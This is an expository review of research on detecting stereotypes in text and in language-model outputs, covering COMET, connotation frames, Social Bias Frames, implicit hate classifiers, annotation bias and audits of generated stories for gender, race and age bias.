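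A name can have a similar effect to a group label. In *SODAPOP*, An, Li and colleagues (2022) tested a version of BERT trained to answer multiple-choice questions about social situations. They kept each situation the same, changed the person's name, and recorded which words in the wrong answers misled the model. Wrong answers containing "violent" misled it about 4% more often, in relative terms, with names common among African American women than with names common among European American women. Wrong answers containing "funny" or "outgoing" misled it more often with the European American women's names. An and colleagues also found that models that had undergone four kinds of bias reduction still treated names differently.

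### What hiding gender can prevent

The main reply to this objection is that Huang and colleagues' version of COMET never receives a name or a pronoun. If "Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA" comes from one story about Tina and another about Tom, COMET gets the same input both times and cannot apply a stereotype about women to only one of them. Any average difference between the results for women and men must therefore come from differences in the anonymised text. If the earlier steps worked properly, this means the stories gave women and men different things to do or described their actions differently.

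This is a good answer to the worry that COMET might invent a difference where the stories have none, but COMET's inferences still determine which trait goes with which event. Suppose female protagonists cook in 40% of stories and male protagonists in 20%. If COMET always infers "caring" from cooking, cooking will lead it to label female protagonists "caring" more often, by 20 percentage points. If it infers "skilled" instead, the same stories will make women appear more skilled. The difference in cooking is real, but the stereotype the researchers report depends on which trait COMET infers from it.

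A gender stereotype could influence that choice even when gender isn't mentioned. Workers who read "PersonX makes dinner" may have imagined a woman and written "caring", but if they had imagined a male chef, they might have written "skilled". COMET would then have learned to associate cooking with care. The placeholder hides the character's gender from COMET, but it can't remove the associations with the event that COMET learned from its training data.

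The placeholder "PersonX" may not be neutral either. *Commonsense or Stereotype*, by Huo, Yu and colleagues, tested two versions of COMET-ATOMIC 2020, a successor to COMET, by pairing 400 events with male names, female names, names used for both genders, and "PersonX". In both, the inferences for "PersonX" were more similar to those for male names than for female names. The other differences were small and didn't always follow stereotypes. For example, one version generated more swear words for female names. This was a student course project on a later model, so it is only weak evidence about Huang and colleagues' results.

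Hiding gender also removes information that human readers use. If Julia and Tom are the protagonists, a man guiding Julia into a parking space and a woman guiding Tom into one both become "CharacterA guided Protagonist into a parking space". COMET therefore treats the two scenes identically, although readers who know the stereotype about women drivers may draw a conclusion about women from Julia's scene but none about men from Tom's. The pipeline can find differences in how often things happen to women and men, but not in what readers conclude from the same event. Restoring the names would allow COMET's inferences to reflect such readers' conclusions, but researchers could no longer tell whether a stereotype came from the story or from COMET.

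A current language model could replace COMET and avoid several of its limitations. It could read the whole spaghetti story at once, describe characters who are acted on, and write a full sentence about what the story implies. Researchers would still have to decide whether to hide a character's gender, and the model might guess it from the events even when the text contains only placeholders.

Recent work has made limited use of this option. Lin and Li's 2025 survey still uses the 2021 study as its example of finding bias through commonsense inference. Muthukumarana and colleagues' November 2026 audit used a current model only to judge 50 pairs of stories. That model agreed only weakly with human readers, so a replacement for COMET would need its own check. Researchers could also give the replacement each story twice, swapping the characters' genders the second time. If the inferred traits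 changed, that would show the model was using gender to interpret the story, and researchers could ask readers whether they did the same.

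## Annotating and generating the implied claim

COMET describes what the character who acts is like, but not the other person. A connotation frame, which is an entry in a lexicon of verbs, covers both by recording what a verb implies about its subject and object beyond its literal meaning. *Connotation Frames* (2015) introduced the idea, with "violate" as its example. Someone who writes that a company violated its workers' trust also implies that the workers suffered and that the company deserves disapproval.

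*Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) added two kinds of entry. A power entry records whether the verb implies more power for its subject or its object. If one person "dominates" another, the subject has more power, and if one person "honours" another, the object does. An agency entry records whether the verb makes its subject seem decisive and able to drive the story forward. "The princess waited for her prince" gives the princess low agency.

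*PowerTransformer* (2020) presents a program for rewriting such sentences. It uses the example "X pursued Y", in which X has high agency. "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor" therefore makes Mey seem more decisive than "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor". The agency entry doesn't cover Y, so "Tom pursued Anna" gives Anna no agency score, even if she is choosing her route and setting traps as Tom pursues her through a forest.

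A character can have high agency and little power. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov, 2019) gives the example "She amuses him". She has high agency because she does the amusing, but he has more power, as a king has more power than his jester.

To score characters, Field and colleagues give each verb a power value v, which is 1 if the subject has more power, −1 if the object does, and 0 if they are equal. Then

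power(subject) = v  and  power(object) = −v

and a character's score is the average over all the verbs that involve them. Take the two sentences "The prince rescued the princess" and "She implored him to stay". "Rescue" has v = 1, so the prince gets 1 and the princess −1. "Implore" has v = −1, so the princess, now the subject, gets −1 again and the prince gets 1. Her average is −1 and his is 1. If the princess rescues the prince and he implores her to stay, the scores swap.

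Word counts cannot make this distinction. Field and colleagues also use a program that analyses grammar and treats the subject of a passive verb as its object, so Anna gets the same score from "Tom guided Anna" and "Anna was guided by Tom". Tom gets a score only from the first, because in the second he is neither subject nor object.

### Power and agency in films

Sap and colleagues asked online workers to judge about 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency, with three workers per verb. The workers saw placeholders, as in "X rescued Y", so that a character's gender could not influence their judgments. Pairs of workers chose the same label only 56% of the time for power and 51% for agency.

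The researchers point out that workers rarely chose opposite labels. If a middle label counts as agreeing with either extreme, agreement rises to 96% for power and 94% for agency. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because 73% of verbs in the finished lexicon give the subject more power and 78% give the subject high agency. Workers who picked labels at random in the lexicon's proportions would avoid opposite labels about 80% of the time for power and 83% for agency.

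The researchers then applied the lexicon to 772 film scripts. About 35% of the characters were women, and the analysis adjusted for how many words each character had. In descriptions of characters' actions, a one-standard-deviation increase in high-agency verbs multiplied the odds that a character was female by e^−0.951, or about 0.39. For verbs that give the subject power, the figure was e^−0.468, or about 0.63. Low-agency verbs were more common for women. Verbs that give the object more power did not differ significantly by gender.

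Such scores can reveal differences that a count of female characters would miss. *Frozen* and Disney's 1950 *Cinderella* both pass the Bechdel test, which requires two named women to talk to each other about something other than a man. But when Sap and colleagues scored the films' Wikipedia plot summaries, Elsa had high power and agency, while Anna and Cinderella, also protagonists, had significantly less of both.

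### When context changes the meaning of a verb

A fixed lexicon entry gives a verb the same implications wherever it appears. Field and colleagues contrast "the hero deserves appellation" with "the boy deserves punishment". Readers thought the writer viewed the hero positively and the boy negatively, but a lexicon has only one entry for "deserve". Similarly, "push" implies force when a woman pushes a man away, but not when a movement pushes society to find the right words.

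Some of the disagreement among annotators comes from such differences. Field and colleagues examined the ratings behind an earlier lexicon of writers' attitudes, for which people had rated each verb in several short sentences. Agreement about the writer's view of the verb's subject was 0.28 when the researchers pooled all the sentences for a verb, and 0.40 when they compared only ratings of the same sentence. On this scale 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so people often disagreed even about the same sentence.

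To make the entries depend on context, Field and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings that change with the surrounding words. They tested it on news articles about accusations of sexual misconduct against the comedian Aziz Ansari. Two annotators ranked the people and organisations in the articles by power. Of 49 pairs, the original lexicon put 28 in the right order (57.1%), counting mentions did about as well, and the new method got 35 right (71.4%). The seven-pair improvement is encouraging but uncertain, especially since the annotators found the task difficult.

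Other errors come from grammar. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) found that the agency lexicon credited gay people with high agency because "homosexual" appeared in the subject of "violate", where it described relationships rather than people. The lexicons also had limited coverage, containing fewer than 30% of the verbs in Field and colleagues' articles.

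*Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) used a more laborious method, in which annotators judged 300 verbs in each of English, Spanish and Russian, with three real newspaper sentences per verb. According to the paper, very high agreement would be a bad sign because it would suggest that the researchers had chosen unusually simple examples.

Connotation frames remain in use. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applies them to Wikipedia's accounts of wars and explains that "survived" suggests vulnerability or reduced control. That reading may suit a civilian in a bombed city, but "she survived the winter alone in the mountains" suggests that she is tough and resourceful.

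Even a perfect connotation frame would not contain a claim about a group. It might score the man as having more power than the woman in "He guided her into the space", just as it might score the instructor as having more power than the pilot in "the instructor guided the pilot". Someone still has to write the implied claim that "women need help with parking".

### A form for writing out the claim

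Sap and colleagues designed Social Bias Frames to collect such sentences. Each frame is a form with seven fields. The table shows the frame for the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women".

| Field | Question for the annotator | Possible answers | Answer for this remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Could anyone find this offensive? | Yes, maybe, no | Yes |
| Intent | Did the author mean to offend? | Yes, probably, probably not, no | Probably not |
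| Lewdness | Does it contain sexual references? | Yes, maybe, no | No |
| Group implication | Does it concern a group and not just an individual? | Yes, no | Yes |
| Targeted group | Which group? | Free text | Women |
| Implied statement | What does it imply about them? | Free text | Women are less qualified |
| In-group language | Could the author belong to the group? | Yes, maybe, no | Maybe |

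The implied statement comes from Sap and colleagues. The other answers are plausible, but another reader could disagree with them, particularly about intent. A manager might sincerely believe that the remark defends fairness, and the form allows for this by separating the author's intent from the offence. The form includes the last field because a joke about women may sound different when a woman tells it.

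The implied statement follows a simple pattern, such as "women are" followed by a description. The pattern makes statements easy to compare but leaves out some of what the remark conveys. For example, "women are less qualified" omits that an employer is considering hiring more women and that the speaker sees this as a choice between women and quality.

Sap and colleagues had workers in the United States and Canada fill in the form for 44,671 social media posts, three workers per post. The resulting corpus has 34,333 distinct pairs of a group and an implied statement. About 31% of the posts came from Reddit forums for dark, mean or offensive jokes, and 27% from hate sites and banned forums. Only 4.5% came from a collection of possible microaggressions, which are small and often unintended slights.

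Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time about whether a post was offensive and 74% of the time about whether it concerned a group. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.51 and 0.48. For in-group language, workers agreed 94% of the time, but the corrected figure was only 0.17. Almost everyone answered "no" to that question, and two people who each say "yes" at random 5% of the time will agree about 90% of the time.

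Most of the workers (82%) were White. If Black readers find different implications in a post about Black people, most of those implications will be missing from the corpus.

### Judging offence and explaining it

Sap and colleagues trained GPT-2 to generate the whole frame from a post, one answer after another. Its F1 score for offensiveness was 78.8 out of 100. About 90% of the posts it labeled offensive were offensive according to the workers, but it missed about 30% of the offensive posts.

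GPT-2 did worse on the implied statements than on the names of the groups, though the scores make it hard to tell how much worse. Sap and colleagues measured how many words and word sequences the model's statements shared with those the workers had written. One of these measures, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both sentences. GPT-2 scored 46.5 out of 100 for implied statements and 71.3 for group names.

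Word overlap is a poor measure of similarity in meaning. Suppose the worker wrote "women are less qualified". The statement "women are more qualified" shares three of its four words with this and would score 75. "Female candidates are worse" shares only "are" and would score 25, although it makes nearly the same claim. Checking implied claims this way therefore has the same weakness as using word lists to find them. The score for implied statements also cannot be compared directly with the F1 score for offensiveness, because they measure different things.

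In one of the researchers' examples of errors, a teacher tells a Black student who has missed the bin with a paper ball that he is a disgrace to his race. The workers wrote that the post implies Black people are good at basketball, or should be. GPT-2 wrote "black people are trash". Its answer evidently captured that the post was about Black people and was insulting, but not why missing a throw would be a disgrace. For a post about an election won by Hamas, GPT-2 gave the implied claim as Muslims being terrorists, while the workers gave it as Muslims being authoritarian.

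Sap and colleagues conclude that the model did well when the implied statement shared words with the post, and otherwise tended to produce a generic stereotype about the group. They chose the examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often this happened. This would be a serious fault when analyzing stories, because a model that produces a familiar stereotype at any mention of women would produce one for the parking scene, but also for a scene where a woman parks perfectly.

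In another example, GPT-2 classified a post as inoffensive, while the workers wrote that it implied women are not good actors. The poster complains about all-female casts, then admits never noticing the hundreds of films without any female characters. This is probably a joke mocking people who make that complaint. If so, the post implies something about those people, and GPT-2's answer was closer to correct than the workers'.

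In *CO-STAR*, Kwon and Gopalan (2021) tried to make the statements more specific by adding a field for the stereotype's central idea, in at most three words. For the basketball post, this was "athletic skill". They trained GPT-2 on about 12,000 posts from Sap and colleagues' corpus and compared versions with and without the new field on 500 other posts. Most outputs were similar, but where they differed, the new field usually helped. For example, after identifying "gender norms", a model wrote that men need to act manly. But when a model identified the wrong idea, its statement could be wrong too, and subtly worded posts remained difficult.

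The instructions asked workers for one stereotype per post. The most common description, in 1,010 cases, was that the group is "marginalized for a joke", which could apply to almost any offensive joke. A model trained only on posts annotated with a stereotype also has no examples of text that implies nothing about a group.

### Six kinds of implicit hate

Latent Hatred, ElSherief and colleagues' collection of tweets from American hate groups and their followers, extends the approach from stereotypes to implicit hate in general. It has six main categories:

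- White grievance presents the majority as the real victims of racism.
- Incitement to violence includes displays of group pride and praise for hateful ideologies.
- Inferiority language implies that one group is worth less than another.
- Irony covers sarcasm, humour and satire used to demean a group.
- Stereotypes and misinformation link a group with something bad, such as crime.
- Threats and intimidation include calls to take away a group's rights.

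These distinctions were too subtle for online workers, whose agreement was below 30% in early trials. The researchers instead trained three assistants, who reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.61 and then 0.55. After examples of the rarer categories were added, the collection had 6,346 implicitly hateful posts. Stereotypes made up 17.9% of these, and the rest were other kinds of hostility.

The best version of BERT scored 70.4 at separating implicit hate from harmless tweets, but only 58.6 at choosing the category of hate. It mistook 36.3% of the incitement posts, 23.3% of the stereotypes and 5.5% of the threats for harmless tweets.

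ElSherief and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to name the target of each post and write the implied statement. For a tweet claiming that Black people only seem to thrive in White countries, GPT-2 wrote that the implied statement was that Black people are inferior, while the annotator wrote that they can't survive without White people. GPT-2's version fits the tweet but is more general, and it omits the claim of dependence that distinguishes the tweet from other racist remarks. The researchers were more optimistic about these results than Sap and colleagues had been about theirs, and argued that counting shared words probably understated the model's performance.

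### Misses and false alarms since 2025

GPT-2 and BERT are now old and very small. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) trained newer models on Latent Hatred. Each model turns a whole text into one vector, which a small classifier labels as hateful or not. The table compares two of them with BERTweet, a version of BERT for tweets.

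| Model | Implicit hate missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 18.3% | 21.4% |
| NV-Embed | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| Jasper | 26.4% | 10.3% |

The newer models raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more hate. NV-Embed tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people, and to miss hateful ones about the American right. Its scores also depended on which group was named. It gave "Jews are stupid" a 0.69 probability of being hateful, "White people are stupid" 0.53, and "They are stupid" 0.41. Some difference may be justified, since "they" could refer to a football team.

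A general language model can classify the tweets without being trained on them. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model that is no longer current, whether each tweet was hate speech. Its F1 score, averaged over hateful and harmless tweets, was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a small classifier trained on the tweets. It scored only 0.26 when choosing one of the six categories, compared with 0.51 for the small classifier.

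The category result probably underestimates Gemini, because the prompt named the categories without defining them. Gemini scored 0.08 on incitement, a category that includes displays of group pride. A model given only the word "incitement" would not guess this, whereas the trained classifier could learn it from examples.

Brook and Markov also used Gemini to explain each post, and gave the explanation to the small classifier together with the post. The best arrangement raised the classifier's score from 0.72 to 0.75. But the explanations also made the classifier miss 158 hateful posts it had caught without them, and flag 187 harmless ones it had passed. One of the harmless posts warned that joining a far-right movement ruins people's lives. Gemini's explanation described the movement's racist ideology, and the classifier apparently took this as evidence that the post was hateful.

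Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers marked wrong because the labels are faulty. Brook and Markov found many doubtful labels. For example, Latent Hatred labels a tweet as hateful although it seems only to report that Israeli Jews are moving to Berlin.

The large Qwen3Guard model missed a smaller share of the implicit hate in the test by Sabadin and colleagues. But that test used different texts, including harmless ones chosen to resemble hate, so its results are not directly comparable with those in the table above. None of these results comes from the strongest models of 2026, which may do considerably better.

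Some of Gemini's explanations included good implied claims. One meme shows a woman looking at a car engine, captioned "What am I looking at? This isn't the kitchen". Gemini's explanation was that the joke relies on the stereotype that a woman's place is in the kitchen, and that she would therefore know nothing about cars. GPT-2's generic statements contain no such reasoning. But Gemini's explanations could also sound confident and be wrong. In another meme, it mistook Bill Cosby for a sitcom character and so missed an allusion to drugging women. Brook and Markov measured only how the explanations affected the classifier, and suggest that future work should evaluate the explanations themselves.

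### Stereotypes in the model that reads

A language model that reads a story may also add its own stereotypes. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 211 short biographical texts, varied only the name in each, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether the person was intelligent or lazy.

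The models answered that a person was self-disciplined 6 percentage points less often on average when the name was Black instead of White, and that a person was aggressive 1.2 points more often. With Asian names, they answered "intelligent" 4.3 points more often and "confident" 3.6 points less often. Most models shifted in the same direction, but for many of these questions the shift was statistically significant in only a few individual models.

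Hiring was an exception. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with White names. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected this bias because outsiders test for it most often. A check that covered only hiring would have missed the other shifts.

Dialect had much larger effects. When Törnberg wrote the same content in African American English instead of standard English, the models labeled the tone professional 77 points less often and the text toxic 9 points more often. Professionalism is arguably partly a matter of following conventions, but that explanation is less convincing for toxicity because the content was the same.

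Törnberg compared names only within each gender, so his results don't show whether models judge women and men differently. But some name effects are as large as the 4.2-percentage-point gender gap that Wan and Chang found in ChatGPT's biographies, so a gender bias of similar size would matter in a model that labels text.

Comparing a sample of the model's labels with human ones may not reveal the problem. If a model answers "yes" about half the time, the difference between its "yes" rates for 100 texts about women and 100 about men has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily hide a bias of 4 points. The human readers may also share the stereotype. Törnberg's method works better because changing only the name in a text removes most of the random variation between texts.

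A model needs to know the driver's gender to predict what readers may infer about women, so hiding the names doesn't work for implied claims. But the model is biased if it uses her gender to conclude that she drives badly. A researcher could ask one question about the driver and another about what some readers might conclude about women. If the researcher then changes the driver to a man, the answer about the driver should stay the same, but the answer about readers may change.

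### From hostile posts to friendly stories

Most training data for detecting implied claims consists of hostile social media posts. Connotation frames are the main exception. Sap and colleagues tested their power and agency lexicon on films, and its entries for "rescue" and "wait" apply equally well to a friendly story.

The format of an implied statement also carries over. "Women need help with parking" has the same structure as "women are less qualified", and an editor can agree or disagree with either. Kwon and Gopalan note that implicit stereotypes are not always hostile, and the format can also express benevolent ones, such as "women are naturally caring".

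The procedure for collecting the statements does not carry over so easily. In Social Bias Frames, annotators reach the questions about groups only if they first say that a post might be offensive. Someone who sees the parking scene as charming would answer "no", and the form would end before they could write anything about women. The corpus would record the scene as harmless, and a model trained on it would learn to treat inoffensive text as free of stereotypes.

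Hostile posts also tend to be easier to interpret than stories. They are usually about a group, whereas a story is about Julia or Tom, and the reader has to decide whether the character represents anyone else. A tweet is short enough for a model to judge on its own, but a story may build an implication from a dozen small events. And the question about an author's intent has no clear answer when a language model wrote the story.

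A model's performance can drop even when it is trained on one collection of hostile text and tested on another. Cheremetiev and colleagues trained NV-Embed on Latent Hatred and tested it on three other collections. These are its F1 scores, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, alongside its scores when it was trained and tested on the same collection.

| Test collection | Trained on Latent Hatred | Trained on the same collection |
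|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames posts | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| DynaHate, posts that people wrote to fool a classifier | 72.6 | 90.4 |
| ToxiGen, machine-written statements about minorities | 84.8 | 86.7 |

The small drop for ToxiGen shows that a model trained on tweets can still do well on machine-written text. But ToxiGen's statements are about minorities, and the model has to decide whether they are toxic. Neither Cheremetiev and colleagues nor Brook and Markov tested their systems on stories with a friendly tone.

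False alarms would also become a bigger problem if few stories imply a stereotype. Suppose that 5% do, and that NV-Embed had the same error rates on stories as on Latent Hatred. Among 1,000 stories, it would correctly flag about 40 of the 50 that imply a stereotype and wrongly flag about 136 of the other 950. Only about 40 of its 176 warnings, or 23%, would be correct, compared with 69% on the tweets.

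A better annotation form for stories would ask what, if anything, the story suggests about a group, instead of asking about offence. It would need to accept "nothing" as an answer and keep the answers of readers who disagree. For the parking scene, one reader might write "women need help with parking", another might write "men assume that women need help with parking", and a third might answer "nothing". The first two answers share most of their words, but only the first is a stereotype about women.

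## Stereotypes that appear only across many stories

Distributional bias is a pattern across many texts that links a group with a role or trait, though each text alone may be harmless. For example, a story about a nurse named Anna who calms a frightened patient suggests little about women, since the nurse needs some name and many nurses are women. A careful annotator asked what the story implies about a group would correctly answer "nothing". But if a model writes a thousand stories about nurses and every nurse is a woman, an annotator who judges each story separately will answer "nothing" a thousand times and miss the pattern.

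The pattern can affect people even though few of them read a thousand stories from one model. A child who hears a generated story every night will encounter part of it within a year. Other readers see only one story, but it adds to the portrayals of nurses they already know from films and books.

Extreme patterns show up within a few stories, but weaker ones can take hundreds to detect. If a model chose each nurse's gender at random with equal odds, ten nurses in a row would all be women only about once in 1,024 attempts. A researcher needs about 400 stories about nurses alone to distinguish a model that makes 55% of its nurses women from one that makes 50%, with a margin of two standard errors. An audit of many groups and roles can therefore need hundreds of thousands of stories.

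*Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) is an early audit of this kind. Lucy and Bamman took sentences about main characters, without gendered pronouns, from 402 books of contemporary fiction and had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue each one five times. GPT-3 sometimes made the same character a man in one continuation and a woman in another, so they could pair stories that began with the same sentence, 7,334 stories in all. They then used a program that sorts vocabulary into 50 topics to estimate each topic's share of each story. In these pairs, family took up 0.7 percentage points more of the stories about women and appearance 0.6 more, while war took up 0.6 more of the stories about men. An average topic takes up only 2% of a story, so these differences are substantial across the whole set, but a reader wouldn't notice them in a single pair.

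The identical openings rule out the prompt as the cause. But they left the character's gender open, so GPT-3 may have begun a war story first and written "he" afterwards. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by specifying the gender in the prompt.

### One fixed trait per story

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, fixed one trait of the main character in each prompt and recorded which other traits the models added. The study had five steps:

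1. The researchers listed 19 attributes, such as gender, religion and income, with 79 possible values in total. They combined each value with 36 situations, such as playing chess or fixing a broken computer, which gave 79 × 36 = 2,844 prompts.
2. Native speakers prepared the prompts in ten languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese.
3. Each of 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered every prompt once with a story of about 200 words. This gave 2,844 × 10 × 23 = 654,120 stories.
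4. Three smaller models read each story and recorded the main character's value for every attribute. The majority answer counted, and the value was "unknown" if they disagreed or found no clear evidence.
5. Statistical tests identified pairs of values that occurred together more often than chance would explain, with a correction for the large number of comparisons. The researchers kept a pair only if its lift, a measure of how strongly the two values go together, was at least 2.

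The prompts encouraged the models to include details such as religion, education and housing, which many ordinary stories leave out. The results therefore show what the models write when they include such details, but not how often they would include them without that encouragement.

The fourth step could have created the associations that the study was meant to measure. If a model reading a story about a builder assumed that he had left school early, it would record a link between manual work and low education that the story didn't contain. The instructions therefore forbade inferring one attribute from another. When the researchers checked 30 English and French stories by hand, the recorded values contradicted their reading in 4.8% of cases. The rate was zero for gender and 13.3% for profession, or four stories in 30. The researchers did not check the other eight languages.

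### How lift works

Lift compares how common a trait is in one group with how common it is overall:

Lift(a, b) = P(B = b | A = a) / P(B = b)

Here a is the value fixed in the prompt, such as "non-binary", and b is a value the model added, such as "works in the arts". A lift of 1 means the trait is as common in this group as in all the groups combined. The figures below are invented.

| Gender in the prompt | Stories | Character works in the arts | Lift |
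|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 100 | 10 | 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 |
| Woman | 100 | 14 | 0.14 / 0.30 = 0.47 |
| Non-binary person | 100 | 66 | 0.66 / 0.30 = 2.2 |
| All | 300 | 90 | |

The pair "non-binary" and "works in the arts" has a lift above the threshold of 2. Lift understates the contrast between non-binary characters and the men and women, because the overall rate of 30% includes the non-binary characters. Among the men and women, 12% work in the arts, and the rate among non-binary characters is 5.5 times as high.

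A trait can have a high lift in a group even if most members of the group don't have it. Across the 12 models that linked business, finance and law with being Jewish, the reported lift was 8.8. If 3% of all characters with a known religion were Jewish, that lift would mean that about 26% of the characters in those professions were Jewish.

The threshold also excludes some strong patterns. Because no more than 100% of a group can have a trait, lift cannot exceed 1 / P(B = b). Suppose half of a model's characters are women, and so are 95% of its nurses. The lift is 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, which falls below the threshold. Le Jeune and colleagues report that about 60% of GPT-5.4's characters were women. If that share holds in each comparison, no trait can have a lift above 1 / 0.60 ≈ 1.67 for "woman", even if every character with that trait is a woman. A short list of gender associations is therefore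 weak evidence that a model treats women and men alike.

### Which associations people called harmful

Pooling all ten languages produced 784 associations, and testing each language separately produced 1,469. Many appeared in both sets, leaving 1,580 unique associations. Le Jeune and colleagues then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About eight people rated each one, and the researchers called an association harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

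By this standard, 118 of the 784 pooled associations (15%) were harmful. Each model produced between 20 and 45 of them, and larger models did not produce fewer. Twenty-four of the 118 occurred in at least 12 of the 23 models. The last column below gives the majority answer to a separate question about whether the pattern is common in real-world data.

| Trait in the prompt | Trait the models added | Models | Lift | Mean harm rating | Common in reality? |
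|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Works in the arts | 23 | 2.9 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 | 3.7 | No |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 | 2.7 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Works in agriculture | Illiterate | 5 | 7.7 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Widowed | Disabled | 5 | 2.3 | 3.7 | No |
| Woman | Works in administrative support | 3 | 2.5 | 3.9 | Yes |

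The participants judged summaries of the associations without seeing the stories. One summary, for example, said that low-income characters had only a basic education more often than richer characters did. Because the summaries made these claims explicit, the ratings do not show whether someone reading the stories would have drawn the same conclusions. The instructions may also have influenced the participants, because one example said that linking basic education with conservative politics could be seen as harmful, and that association later appeared on the harmful list. About 90% of the participants were White, so the panel may have missed stereotypes better known elsewhere.

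An association may also come from a trait other than the one in the prompt. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that "Christian" in an English prompt often leads a model to write about a working-class Latin American immigrant. The association with low education would then reflect a stereotype about these immigrants more than one about Christians.

The 23 models rated the same associations for harm, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings. The models' ratings were slightly lower overall, by 0.11 points, and they used the top rating about a third as often as people did. They underestimated harm most for attributes such as age, religion, education and income, by 0.13 to 0.31 points, but overestimated it for gender by 0.12. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that fairness research has long concentrated on gender.

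With the same threshold of 4, models and people agreed on whether an association was harmful in 77% of cases. A model that always answered "harmless" would agree with people more often, about 85% of the time, because people classed about that share of the pooled associations as harmless.

### Who appears when the prompt doesn't specify

Lift compares groups, so it cannot detect a pattern that all of them share. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Most of the 11,800 stories had the same plot. The main character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a small dispute by turning to tradition and organising events for the neighbours. A single Kenyan or Norwegian story with this plot is unobjectionable. The plot's lift would be close to 1 for every country, even though the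 stories leave out nearly everything else that people in those countries do. Rettberg and Wigers regard this sameness as a form of bias in its own right.

A model's default characters can be equally uniform. Sojib and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B to write stories for "an older adult", "a younger adult" or just "a person" about 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking and making friends. Each model answered every prompt three times, which produced 594 stories (22 subjects × 3 wordings × 3 models × 3 repeats). Claude Opus 5.5 then estimated each protagonist's age and recorded who solved the main problem and who helped.

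When the prompt mentioned only "a person", the median age of the protagonist was 30, compared with 23 in the stories for younger adults and 72 in those for older adults. Of the 198 protagonists in the "a person" stories, only 6% were between 40 and 59, a far smaller share than in any real adult population. Another 15 were 60 or over, all from Gemini. Most stories did not state an age, so Claude estimated it from clues such as career stage. The median was also 30 among the stories that stated one.

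A single story in which a 30-year-old opens a savings account would not seem ageist. Sojib and colleagues also locate the problem in repetition across stories rather than in any one story. They add that an audit requesting only stories about older people would miss the problem, because the prompts would supply the characters the model otherwise leaves out. Finkley and colleagues found a similar default in animal stories, which had few female characters.

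Asking for an older character did not produce much variety either. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur.

### Bias in plot and praise

The stories also gave older and younger protagonists different roles in the plot. The table gives the percentage of stories in which the protagonist solved the main problem and the percentage in which someone from another generation helped.

| Model | Solves the problem: younger | Solves the problem: older | Helped by another generation: younger | Helped by another generation: older |
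|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 58% | 58% | 25% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 76% |
| Llama | 64% | 33% | 19% | 50% |
| All three | 57% | 46% | 30% | 55% |

Older protagonists solved fewer of their own problems in the combined figures, but the difference is not statistically significant and comes entirely from Llama. The evidence about who helps whom is stronger. All three models more often had a younger person help an older protagonist than an older person help a younger one. Younger protagonists often got help from someone their own age, while older protagonists rarely did.

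When Sojib and colleagues read a selection of the stories themselves, they also found that older protagonists more often had decisions made for them. In one story, a daughter has her father's home renovated and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." In another, an automated refrigerator locks a drawer to protect its older owner. Younger protagonists more often received guidance and then chose for themselves, as when an older mentor calls professional development "a map you redraw".

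A reader might notice condescension in the daughter's remark, but a grandson who explains a transit app to his grandmother is just being kind. The stereotype becomes visible only across many stories, where the grandmother rarely explains anything to her grandson.

Praise can carry the same assumption, as in the description of Margaret as eager for change "despite her age". Another protagonist learns to present with confidence "without apologizing for her age", which suggests that she might have been expected to apologize. In a story without any such phrase, Arthur wins an award as "Innovation Lead" where the reader expects a retirement plaque. One such surprise is pleasant, but if older characters' successes are usually surprising, the stories together present competence in old age as an exception. Sojib and colleagues quote several examples but do not count them, so it is unclear how common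 this pattern is.

The figures for help are also uncertain, because the researchers did not compare Claude's coding with independent human coding. The prompts were ambiguous too, and Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have read a story "for an older adult" as one meant for an older reader.

### Gender, class and language in children's stories

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of audit to bedtime stories in eight languages. It built on *Biased Tales* (Rooein and colleagues, 2025). Ouyang, Luo and colleagues say it suggests that stories for non-Western children emphasise traditional themes more than modern ones.

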